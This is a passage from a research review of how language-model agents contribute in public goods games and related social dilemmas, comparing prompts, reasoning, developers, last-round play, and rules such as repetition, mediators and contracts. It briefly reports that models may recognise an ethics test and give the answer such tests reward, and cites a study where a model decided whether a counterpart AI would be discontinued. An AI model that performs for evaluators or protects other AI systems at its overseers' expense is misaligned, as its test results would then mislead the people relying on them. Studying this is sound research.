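Teo's paper is a working draft by a single researcher and covers only one older model family. Bin Tareaf's experiment included one reasoning model, which completed only one public goods run. Neither study provides usable evidence on how reasoning models behave over ten rounds of this game, so their results don't conflict with the decline in o1-mini's contributions in the game with a choice of groups.

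### A three-player game in which contributions fell

Contributions did decline in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025). Three agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played ten rounds, with prompts in English or Vietnamese. In each round, an agent either contributed 10 points or kept them. The multiplier was 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so an agent lost 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points by contributing, but each agent gained 1, 10 or 19 points if all three contributed.

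Across these conditions, roughly 40–60% of agents contributed at the start, and the rate fell over the following rounds. Agents contributed more under higher multipliers for most of the game, in all three models and both languages, but their contributions still declined. The decline was fairly smooth in English, while in Vietnamese contributions often dropped sharply in the first few rounds and ended lower. By the last rounds, most groups had settled on keeping their points.

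The prompt explains some of this, because it instructed each agent to maximise its own payoff, stated the current round and gave the agent a cooperative or selfish personality. Agents with the selfish personality contributed at most about 2% of the time, so their contributions could hardly fall. Most of the decline must therefore have come from groups that included cooperative agents. Some agents with the cooperative personality were still contributing late in the game, while others had stopped.

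These agents also had to output only their choice, so the lack of written reasoning can't by itself explain why contributions held up in Teo's experiment. The lack of a selfish goal can't either, because Teo's competitive prompt also asked agents to maximise their own earnings, and most combinations with that prompt still showed no decline. The all-or-nothing choice in this game may partly explain the difference. An agent that wants to give slightly less than its groupmates can go from 10 tokens to 9 in Teo's game, but here it has to stop contributing altogether.

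Huynh and colleagues planned ten runs per condition, but their averages use ten for Mistral Large, eight for Claude and six for GPT-4o. The decline appears across models and languages, so it is unlikely to be chance variation in a few runs. The difference between languages is less certain. With cooperative personalities, the gap between English and Vietnamese reached 29 percentage points and was largest for GPT-4o, the model with the fewest runs, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both languages.

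## How the stated goal, the wording and the visible information change contributions

Huynh and colleagues instructed every agent to maximise its own payoff, so an agent that kept its tokens may simply have been following instructions. Li and Shirado gave their agents no goal, so those that kept their tokens had to supply one themselves. The table compares the prompts in the main experiments so far.

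| Experiment | Goal given to the agent | Other cues |
|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise its total points | Choices labelled A0 and A1, game not named |
| Liu and colleagues | Maximise its own long-run total | 99% chance of another round |
| Huynh and colleagues | Maximise its own payoff | Cooperative or selfish personality |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None | Game named, running total and past rank shown |
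| Li and Shirado | None | Strategy, trust and future interaction described as uncertain |
| Teo, neutral version | None | Game called a "decision task" |

### An instruction with one correct answer

In the one-round public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, three players each keep a point or contribute it, and each contributed point returns m = 0.5 points to every player. Keeping the point therefore earns a player half a point more, whatever the others do. An agent that contributes after being told to maximise its points has either miscalculated or disobeyed. Tewolde and colleagues explicitly assume that the points stand for everything the agent cares about. Under that assumption, a contribution of zero shows that a model can competently pursue a goal it is given, but it shows very little about which goal the model would pursue if nobody gave it one.

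A contribution doesn't necessarily show goodwill either. GPT-4o kept its point about 80% of the time in this game, less often than the newer models. The rules let agents choose a probability for each action, and Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes identified one action as dominant but still randomised, to "stay unpredictable".

GPT-4o had no stated goal in Li and Shirado's experiment and contributed in 96% of trials, but 15 reasoning steps lowered that to 33%. Tewolde and colleagues gave it a goal and also asked it to think step by step, so most of the gap between the two experiments could come from the written reasoning rather than the goal.

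A selfish instruction is neither necessary nor sufficient for free-riding. In a repeated game, a selfish goal can favour contributing. Liu and colleagues told their agents to aim for long-term rewards in order to discourage short-sighted defection, and two of their seven models contributed almost every time. In Li and Shirado's experiment, several reasoning models free-rode without being told to pursue a selfish goal.

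The stated goal may still make free-riding more common, and an experiment could test this by changing only the goal. Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* comes close to this, because all its prompts for instruction-tuned models share a paragraph of rules and differ only in the introduction and the final question. Most models' contributions did not fall much even with the competitive version, but those models answered without written reasoning.

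### The same game as a business story

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) gave agents no explicit goal and varied the story around the game. Nine models each played a repeated game with one partner, a script that always contributed either everything or nothing. Each month the agent received a sum of money, decided how much to pay into a pool and got back half the pool. It reasoned step by step before choosing and could see its memories of the past three rounds. In half the versions, an agent whose money fell below 20 went bankrupt and the game ended.

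One version was neutral, and the others used these stories:

- Privacy: two competing AI companies pay into a fund that protects users' privacy.
- Cleaner: two competing makers of a household cleaner pay for a shared plant that makes an ingredient environmentally safe.
- Contract: two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them, so contributing less means lying.

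The table gives the percentage of money contributed, averaged over both kinds of partner and over the versions with and without bankruptcy.

| Model | Neutral | Privacy | Cleaner | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32 | 96 | 90 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 79 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 | 64 | 73 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 | 68 | 71 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 | 34 | 43 | 87 |
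| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 26 | 15 | 57 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 7 | 51 | 81 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 1 | 2 | 32 | 55 |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 41 |

The neutral results resemble those of Li and Shirado. The three reasoning models and DeepSeek-V3 contributed little or nothing, although nobody had told them to maximise anything. But o3-mini's contributions rose from 7% in the neutral version to 100% under the contract, so its free-riding did not reflect a fixed preference for its own payoff. Average contributions across all nine models rose from 20% to 78%.

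The published story prompts change the payoffs as well as the tone, because the pool is split but not multiplied. An agent that pays in 93 while its partner pays nothing gets 46.5 back, and the partner receives the other 46.5. With two players and m = 0.5, a contribution moves money between them without adding any, so the pair gains nothing financially even if both contribute everything. The only reasons to contribute come from the story: a kept promise, safer products or better privacy. The experiment therefore measures whether an agent will pay to meet an obligation, not whether it will give up tokens to raise the group's earnings.

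High contributions under the contract may also be a form of obedience. The agent reads that it has signed a contract to report truthfully and that it earned 93, and then has to report an amount. The honest answer is also the easiest, since the agent only has to copy the number. In the other two stories, a notice gives the amount the company is required or needs to pay.

Backmann and colleagues suggest that contributions were highest in the contract story because it makes the players partners, while the other stories make them competitors. The contract story is also the only one with an explicit promise to the other player, which could explain the result equally well.

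Backmann and colleagues also turned each story into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the agent chose between numbered options such as reporting its true earnings and reporting zero. With a cooperative partner and no risk of bankruptcy, DeepSeek-R1 never reported honestly in this version of the contract story, but it contributed 100% in the public goods version. They suggest that listing the dishonest choice as an option makes it look legitimate. The payoffs also differed, so the wording may be only part of the reason.

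Smaller changes in wording seemed to matter little. When Backmann and colleagues tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on three paraphrases of two prompts, cooperation changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But this was a weak test, because three of the four original results were at 100% or close to zero, and a model that always contributes under a contract is unlikely to stop when the prompt is paraphrased.

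### Partners who never pay and the risk of bankruptcy

In the neutral version, the partner's behaviour had a large effect on some models. Without a risk of bankruptcy, Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed 91% when its partner always contributed and 7% when its partner never did, while GPT-4o contributed 61% and 8%. Both models behaved like conditional cooperators. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B contributed nothing with either partner.

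These patterns changed under the contract, again without bankruptcy. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini reported all their earnings every month, even when their partner always reported zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B now contributed 100% with an honest partner but 10% and 17%, respectively, with a dishonest one. When bankruptcy was possible and its partner was dishonest, DeepSeek-R1 contributed 8.3% in every run. That would fit a twelve-month game in which it reported honestly once, saw that its partner had not, and reported zero from then on.

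The risk of bankruptcy generally lowered contributions, sometimes drastically. With a partner who always paid, o3-mini went from contributing everything to contributing nothing in the privacy story, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 88% to 6% in the cleaner story. Self-preservation does not fully justify these drops. If both players contribute everything, each ends the month with half of their combined money, so the agent goes bankrupt only when the two have less than 40 between them.

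By contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet once reported all 39 it had earned because it had signed the contract. Its partner had reported zero for three months, and Claude calculated that honest reporting would probably leave it with 19.5, just below the limit.

Backmann and colleagues ran each combination five times, and the results often varied widely between runs. Llama-3.3-70B's standard deviation exceeded 40 percentage points in several versions of the game. For models that vary this much, differences between individual versions are uncertain, but the rise from the neutral version to the contract version appears in all nine models.

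### Seeing what other agents contribute

Experimenters can also change contributions by changing what agents see, while keeping the goal and the story the same. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play 20 rounds, contributing between 0 and 20 tokens with m = 0.5. They gave the agents no goal but encouraged contributing, by explaining in the prompt that the group earns more when contributions are high and asking agents to consider how their choice affects later rounds.

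After each round, every agent learned the total in the pool and how far it fell short of the maximum. Ilami and Heydari then added observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past contributions. They varied the number of links from zero to 90, enough for every agent to see all the others' contributions, and ran each setting 12 times.

Groups did best with few or no links. Ilami and Heydari report total payoffs, counting each round 5% less than the one before, but these can be converted into contributions because the average payoff per round in this game is:

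average payoff = 20 + 4 × average contribution

Agents contributed about 13 tokens on average without links and 6 with all 90 links. They earned about 72 tokens per round without links and 43 with them, out of a possible 100.

Ilami and Heydari attribute the fall in contributions to imitation. Agents tended to move toward the contributions they observed, even after accounting for the group-wide trend. But imitation alone should not lower the average much, because if everyone moves toward the average they see, low contributors give more while high contributors give less. For the average to fall, agents must either follow low contributors more closely than high ones or give slightly less than they observe, as people did in the Zurich study.

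Earnings also depended on which agents could see each other. With 40 links, groups earned least when the links formed two tight clusters with few links between them. Ilami and Heydari think free-riding becomes entrenched within each cluster. Evolutionary models often predict the reverse, because clusters of cooperators can do better than the free-riders around them and resist being replaced. In this experiment, the agents only adjusted their choices, and more successful strategies did not replace less successful ones.

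The harm from visibility may be specific to Ilami and Heydari's setup. In Teo's experiment, agents running the same size of Qwen 2.5 saw every groupmate's contribution but still gave 15.6 of 20 tokens in the last round. Those groups had four members instead of ten, and the prompts and marginal returns also differed. Ilami and Heydari tested only one model and one prompt, so their experiment cannot show which of these differences matters.

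### Recognising the game or the test

Models can recognise a textbook game and recall its usual answer even when the prompt does not name it. Tewolde and colleagues labelled the options in their prisoner's dilemma A0 and A1, but Gemini 3 Flash still identified it as a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma". It also correctly calculated that its expected payoff fell as its probability of cooperating rose, so its choice may not have depended on recognising the game.

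*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that disguised the game more thoroughly. The experimenters first removed a hint about the equilibrium, then described the game as a neutral task, then rescaled the payoffs. The larger of the four models still cooperated almost every time. When the experimenters replaced the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an inconsistent mixture of the two choices. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a layer-by-layer readout surged near the last layers in every version with the familiar labels, but peaked early and then declined with the new ones.

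Much of the apparent cooperation therefore depended on the labels. The larger models may have responded more to the favourable meaning of "cooperate" than to the payoffs. The effect may be weaker in a public goods game where agents state an amount, because no option has a name as clearly favourable as "cooperate". But "contribute" is not neutral either, so a version with neutral verbs would be a useful check.

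An agent can recognise the game it is playing without recognising that it is being tested. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reveal the test in their prompt, which refers to "the experiment" and gives the agent an "experimental account". Backmann and colleagues instead cast the agent as a businessman named John. Their models may have contributed more because the obligations influenced their choices, or because they recognised a test of ethics and gave the answer such tests usually reward. Contributions alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

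### The case for a selfish prompt

People usually deploy an agent to serve a particular user or company. From this point of view, telling it to maximise its own points is a reasonable simplification, and more realistic than giving it no goal. Tewolde and colleagues add that cooperative prompts and training help only if users and developers choose to use them. Someone who tells an agent to contribute lowers their own payoff while everyone shares the benefit, so the people writing the prompts also face a public goods game. An experiment with selfish instructions therefore shows what to expect from capable agents that follow instructions.

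This is a good reason to run such experiments, but a single number rarely captures a user's interests. A company also has contracts to keep, laws to follow and a reputation to protect, and it may want its agent to give up some profit for them. Backmann and colleagues had agents act for a single company or business owner, and contributions still ranged from almost nothing to everything depending on the obligations in the story. They did not test the case where an agent has signed a contract and its user also tells it to maximise profit. A deployed agent could easily face that conflict, and the results from the selfish prompts and the moral stories don't show which instruction it would follow.

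## Differences between developers, model generations and final rounds

Models also behave differently when they receive the same prompt, as they did in the neutral game of Backmann and colleagues. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) looked for patterns in these differences by testing 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, which produced 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models had access to this number and the full history of play. The prompts labelled the options with random letters and shuffled the order of the options, so a preference for the first option or for a friendly-sounding label could not raise a model's score.

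### What the cooperation score includes

Ten of the 38 games measure cooperation. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, and three are public goods games with m = 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill split equally and a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. Affonso reports each model's average over all ten games but no separate rates for the public goods games. One figure labels the averages as prisoner's dilemma rates, but the supplement describes them as pooled. All the scores given here are pooled.

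The scores of the most capable models probably come mostly from prisoner's dilemmas. These models played only against scripts, and Affonso lists 13 scripts for the prisoner's dilemma but only three that suit every game. One trial of each game with each suitable script would give 52 prisoner's dilemma trials and 18 others, close to the 72 cooperation trials that Claude Opus 4.6 completed. Public goods games would then make up about an eighth of its score.

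Players in Affonso's public goods games contribute between 0 and 10 tokens, but Affonso does not explain how large a contribution counts as cooperation. The cut-off matters because agents with a higher cooperation rate can still contribute less. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude agents had a cooperation rate of 100% and contributed 10 of their 20 tokens on average, while Gemini agents had a rate of 96% but contributed 12. Affonso's games are also meant for four players, yet each trial pairs a model with one opponent. If only two took part, contributing at m = 0.3 would have lowered collective welfare.

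### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Scores range from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the scores of several model series, from oldest to newest.

| Series | Cooperation score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
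| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso describes a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares a Mini model with a smaller Nano model. Between Mini models, the fall is eightfold. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Each company's larger models moved in the opposite direction from its small ones. GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro.

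Affonso concludes that the developer predicts a model's cooperation better than its size, generation or use of reasoning. However, the developer accounts for only about 40% of the variance between models in the published scores, and scores range by about 50 points among OpenAI's models and among Google's. Developers' rankings also change between experiments. Qwen agents contributed nothing in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, while Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 49.4% in Affonso's games.

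These scores contradict the claim that more capable models cooperate less. GPT-5 Nano, which scored lowest, is the smallest model of its generation, and Anthropic's larger models scored about 30 points higher than its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores also don't consistently separate models that reason from those that don't. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano reason by default, but so does Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso lists all three as models without thinking.

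Turning on extended thinking barely changed the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8% without, 39.3% with) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.5% without, 26.5% with). DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%.

Li and Shirado found that reasoning reduced cooperation much more, but in one-round games with fixed option labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which always contributed in their public goods game, scored only 8.3% in Affonso's games, where the labels were random. The games differ in other ways, but the order of the options alone can have a large effect. Bin Tareaf found that swapping two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

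Contributions can also change greatly during a model's training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) follows Avalon-M1-Mini, a model trained toward a collective objective, through one training run. In a public goods game without punishment, the model contributed 81% of its endowment after 100 training steps, 31% after 150 and 51% after 200. Its reasoning grew from about 700 to 1,100 words per agent over the run, yet it contributed about as much after 200 steps as after 50. A difference between two released versions may therefore depend partly on when the developer stopped training.

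### Different opponents for different models

Affonso tested the models in two designs. In the first, sixteen models, most of them cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and scripts, with five trials per combination. In the second, nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only scripts, with one trial per combination. The two designs therefore used different sets of opponents, which matters because most models respond to what their opponent does.

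The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after their opponent had cooperated or defected in the previous round. The last column gives the share of the opponent's previous moves that were cooperative.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Opponent had cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 67% |
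| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 50% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 31% |

After the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 68% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 37%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did, and Haiku had responded to them at its own rates above, it would have cooperated 51% of the time. By this rough estimate, opponents' moves account for a little under half of the gap. Haiku's own play partly explains why its opponents cooperated less, because a model that defects more also provokes more defection.

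GPT-5 Nano would still have cooperated less than 2% of the time if it had played Claude Opus 4.6's opponents, so the difference between the highest and lowest scores is real. The trends in the Mini and Flash series are also fairly reliable, since all those models were in the larger design and played the same kinds of opponents. The frontier scores are less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 79% for Opus.

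Affonso calls Llama-3.3-70B "anti-reciprocal" because it cooperated more often after its opponent had defected. Pooling the games could produce this result if Llama cooperated less in those where its opponents cooperated more. Llama cooperated 19.9% of the time overall, with a standard deviation between trials of only 9.9 points. Ten independent random choices at the same rate would have a standard deviation of about 12.6 points, so Llama apparently cooperated in about two rounds of ten with almost any opponent. The same model contributed nearly its whole endowment in the game where agents chose their group, played copies of themselves and could reward each other.

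### Three responses to a known last round

Affonso also reports cooperation round by round, again pooled over the cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 66.7% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 67.2% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 66.2% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
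| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

In this experiment's standard prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. A tit-for-tat opponent cooperates first and then copies the model's previous move. Over ten rounds against this opponent, a model earns 30 points by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in the last round and 14 by always defecting.

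Gemini 3 Pro's choices come closest to the 32-point course. It cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Because the last-round rate is zero across all the pooled games, it never cooperated in the last round of a public goods game. Full backward induction would have led it to defect from the start, so it applied only the first step of that argument. This fits the reputation-building theory of Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player cooperates while doing so can still earn something later. The Gemini 3 models' written reasoning also changed at the end, from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

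A model doesn't need special training in reasoning to drop sharply in the last round. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 47.1% to 1.5%.

GPT-5 Nano defected from the first round, which is consistent with backward induction. But it could have made the same choices by applying the one-round dominance argument in each of the ten rounds, without considering the end of the game, and the sample of its reasoning that Affonso prints refers to a dominant strategy. Against an opponent who reciprocates, defecting throughout earns less than half as much as Gemini 3 Pro's strategy.

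Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate fell from 100% to 57%, but hardly any of the drop came at the end. Affonso suggests that the model values cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may just not have applied backward induction. A simpler rule, always copying the opponent's previous move, fits the choices almost as well. It would have produced 72% cooperation after round one, and Opus cooperated 68% of the time. Opus may have cooperated less in later rounds mostly because its opponents did, and the copying rule treats the last round like any other. People cooperate in about 10–20% of final rounds in comparable games.

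Later Claude models may also cooperate for reasons other than reputation. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Claude Fable 5.1 chose whether a counterpart would be discontinued, and telling it that its actions were public made little difference to its choice. Unlike GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 behaved as if they placed some value on the counterpart regardless of the incentives. However, the experiment was not a public goods game and had no announced final round.

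### When the last contribution pays

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a game in which even a selfish player may do best to contribute in the last round. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group has contributed fewer than 120 units after ten rounds, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a stated probability. The group meets the target exactly if each player contributes 2 units per round.

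Suppose all six players have contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, and five of them are about to do so again. If the sixth player also contributes, it keeps 20 units for certain. If it holds back, it keeps 22 units without a catastrophe and nothing with one. Contributing therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and then nothing. Its groups reached the target in 2% of games, although they would have reached it every time if each agent had repeated its previous move. It withheld its contribution as often when the group needed it as when the group didn't, so it apparently reacted to the round number and not to the payoffs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost never made this mistake, but a single Qwen agent made groups with five Gemini agents miss the target in 19 of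 30 games.

Gemini contributed 20 units per game even when the risk was set to zero and contributions helped nobody, so its steady contributions don't show that it understood the incentives. In the same condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen contributed about as much as Gemini, Grok 4.20 contributed 37 units, and only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues also told agents, in an otherwise neutral prompt, that only their own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, where contributing was pointless, Haiku's contributions fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4 and Qwen's from 18.1 to 4.8, while Grok's hardly changed. At 90% risk, where contributing was useful, Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed about 20 units.

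### GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 in a shared-river game

Gemini 4 and the Claude Fable models appear to have no published public goods results. The closest evidence on the late-2026 frontier comes from *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 in a game played on a map. Five agents live near an orchard and a polluted river. An agent scores only by eating apples, which grow only while the river is clean enough, so cleaning is a contribution to a public good. Agents must first discover which combinations of tools remove which waste. They play five trials of 400 steps on the same map and can carry notes from one trial to the next, but they can't talk to each other.

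In teams of a single model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on. That can be an efficient division of labour if total cleaning is maintained, as it was for Claude Opus 5.5, which also earned the most. The GPT-6 teams cleaned less in total and earned less in later trials.

The agents' notes suggest how this happened. One GPT-6 Sol agent cleared no waste in the first two trials but ate 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. For the third, it wrote, "Let them clean while I harvest." Guo and colleagues suggest that agents saw only their own rewards, so they credited their apples to harvesting and overlooked how cleaning had contributed. The agents may have learned from their earnings to free-ride, much as Burton-Chellew and West argue people do.

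In a mixed team with four other models, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning even after noticing that another agent never did, and its share of the cleaning grew over the trials. The team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Opus team. Opus earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. Guo and colleagues tested only three maps, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the contributor lost out, as also happened when Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o with o1.

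## Changing the rules: repetition, reputation, mediators, contracts and committed contributors

Contributing can put an agent at a disadvantage, as cleaning did for Claude Opus 5.5 in the shared-river game. One remedy is to change the rules so that contributing benefits the contributor. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. They used the same models and games for each and told every agent to maximise its own points.

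The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the prisoner's dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and the three-player public goods game with m = 0.5. Under most of the rules, every combination of models played each game three times.

### Free-riding with and without reasoning

Under the ordinary rules, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game and cooperated about half the time in the other games. It was probably still the only contributor in the public goods game. If it contributed 20% of the time and the others never did, the average player would earn 1.017 points and GPT-4o would earn 0.933, close to the actual figures of 1.017 and 0.931.

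Given these results, the claim that free-riding is specific to reasoning models needs revision. Gemini 3 Flash free-rode even with reasoning switched off and an instruction to answer without explanation. Qwen3-30B also free-rode, and the version tested is not a reasoning model. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text from earlier models' reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the agents were told to maximise their own points. GPT-4o received the same instruction, so the newer models may just follow it more reliably. Reasoning may still reduce contributions when agents have no stated goal, as in Li and Shirado's experiment, but turning reasoning off would not stop a capable agent with a selfish goal from free-riding.

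### How each rule can make contributing pay

With repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round and see the last three rounds. Full contribution becomes an equilibrium in this game when that probability reaches 50%, and three rounds of history are enough to sustain it. A player who keeps the point gains 0.5 immediately. If the others respond by keeping theirs for only the three rounds in which they can see the defection, the player's expected loss is 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 0.98.

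With reputation, agents meet new partners every round but can see how those partners behaved before, so an agent that free-rides now may lose the cooperation of later partners. One version shows only the partners' own last three rounds. A fuller version adds the records of the agents those partners played against, which can reveal whether a partner that kept its point was free-riding or punishing a free-rider.

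A mediator is a program that makes the decision for any player who delegates to it. It follows a published plan that depends only on how many players delegate. A good plan for this game is to contribute if all three delegate and otherwise to keep the points. If the other two delegate, the third player earns 1.5 by delegating and 1 by staying out. If either of the others stays out, delegating has the same result as keeping the point, so a player never earns less by delegating than by keeping the point. A plan that also contributes when only two players delegate would fail, because the third could stay out and earn 2.

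A contract sets payments between players based on their actions, and takes effect only if everyone signs. For example, it could require anyone who keeps their point to pay 1 point, split equally between the other two players.

| Players who keep their point | Contributor, no contract | Free-rider, no contract | Contributor, with contract | Free-rider, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | – |
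| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | – | 1 | – | 1 |

Under the contract, a lone free-rider's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and each contributor's rises from 1 to 1.5. When two players keep their points, each pays 1 and gets half a point back from the other. Contributing now earns a player 0.5 more whatever the others do, so it is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 0.5, the amount a player originally lost by contributing, would also make contributing dominant. Players have a reason to sign because a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so nobody can stay out of it and still benefit from the contributions it secures.

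The agents had to design the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed a design and voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every rule, so a rule can make cooperation rational without ensuring that agents cooperate.

### Results in all four games and in the public goods game

Tewolde and colleagues report welfare on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. In the public goods game, average payoffs also show what share of the points agents contributed. The columns labeled "after selection" come from a simulation in which higher-earning models replace lower-earning ones.

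| Rule | Welfare, all games | After selection | Contributed, public goods game | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rules | 0.07 | 0.02 | 3% | 0% |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | 33% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' records only | 0.32 | – | 17% | – |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | – | 10% | – |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 | 47% | 100% |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 | 88% | 100% |

Every rule except contracts worked worse in the public goods game than on average. Under repetition, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often free-rode in the very first round, before any other player had given them a reason to. This hurt the results because each round was weighted by the chance of reaching it, so the first three rounds carried about half the total weight. In their written reasoning about the public goods game, the agents mentioned their own payoff around 90% of the time, but they mentioned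 influencing the other players less often than in other games. O1-mini also didn't mention influencing the other players when it argued for contributing nothing.

With mediators, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often proposed plans for the public goods game that did not make delegating worthwhile. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also delegated inconsistently. This matters when a plan needs all three players to delegate, because if each does so independently 80% of the time, all three do so only 51% of the time.

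In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as keeping the point, whatever the others did. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85 points, less than if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. At the overall contribution rate, a player who always contributed would have earned about 1.4 without any contract payments, so the payments must have lowered Claude's earnings considerably. Those earnings varied greatly across the three repetitions, however, so a few bad contracts may explain the low average.

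### When better-earning models replace worse ones

People who deploy agents will probably switch to models that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of all six models and repeatedly increased the share of the models that did better against the current population. Under the ordinary rules, GPT-4o disappeared and welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Under repetition, mediators and contracts, welfare rose to about 1. The simulation could not include reputation, because agents in the reputation setting had no fixed partners.

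When Li and Shirado mixed GPT-4o with o1, each operator would have gained by switching to o1, even though the group would have lost. Three of the rules tested here reversed that conflict. In the repeated public goods game, Claude and both versions of Gemini earned at least 1.49 points against the final population, while GPT-5.2 earned 1.29 and Qwen3-30B earned 1.24. Some models could therefore sustain almost full cooperation with each other, and the initial average was low because they were mixed with models that could not.

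The simulation selected only among six existing models, none built to exploit the others. It also depended on some models cooperating with each other from the start, because a population of unconditional free-riders would have stayed at zero.

### Why reputation did poorly

In the first round of the public goods game with reputation, every model except the two Gemini versions free-rode at least half the time. Many agents therefore started with a bad record, and agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round.

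Reputation also leaves agents more to work out than a contract does. Tewolde points out in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that a contract states the new incentives directly, while agents in a reputation system must interpret a history and predict behaviour from it. The agents had no way to agree on a norm for doing this. They expressed uncertainty about others' intentions in 58% of their justifications, more than under any other rule.

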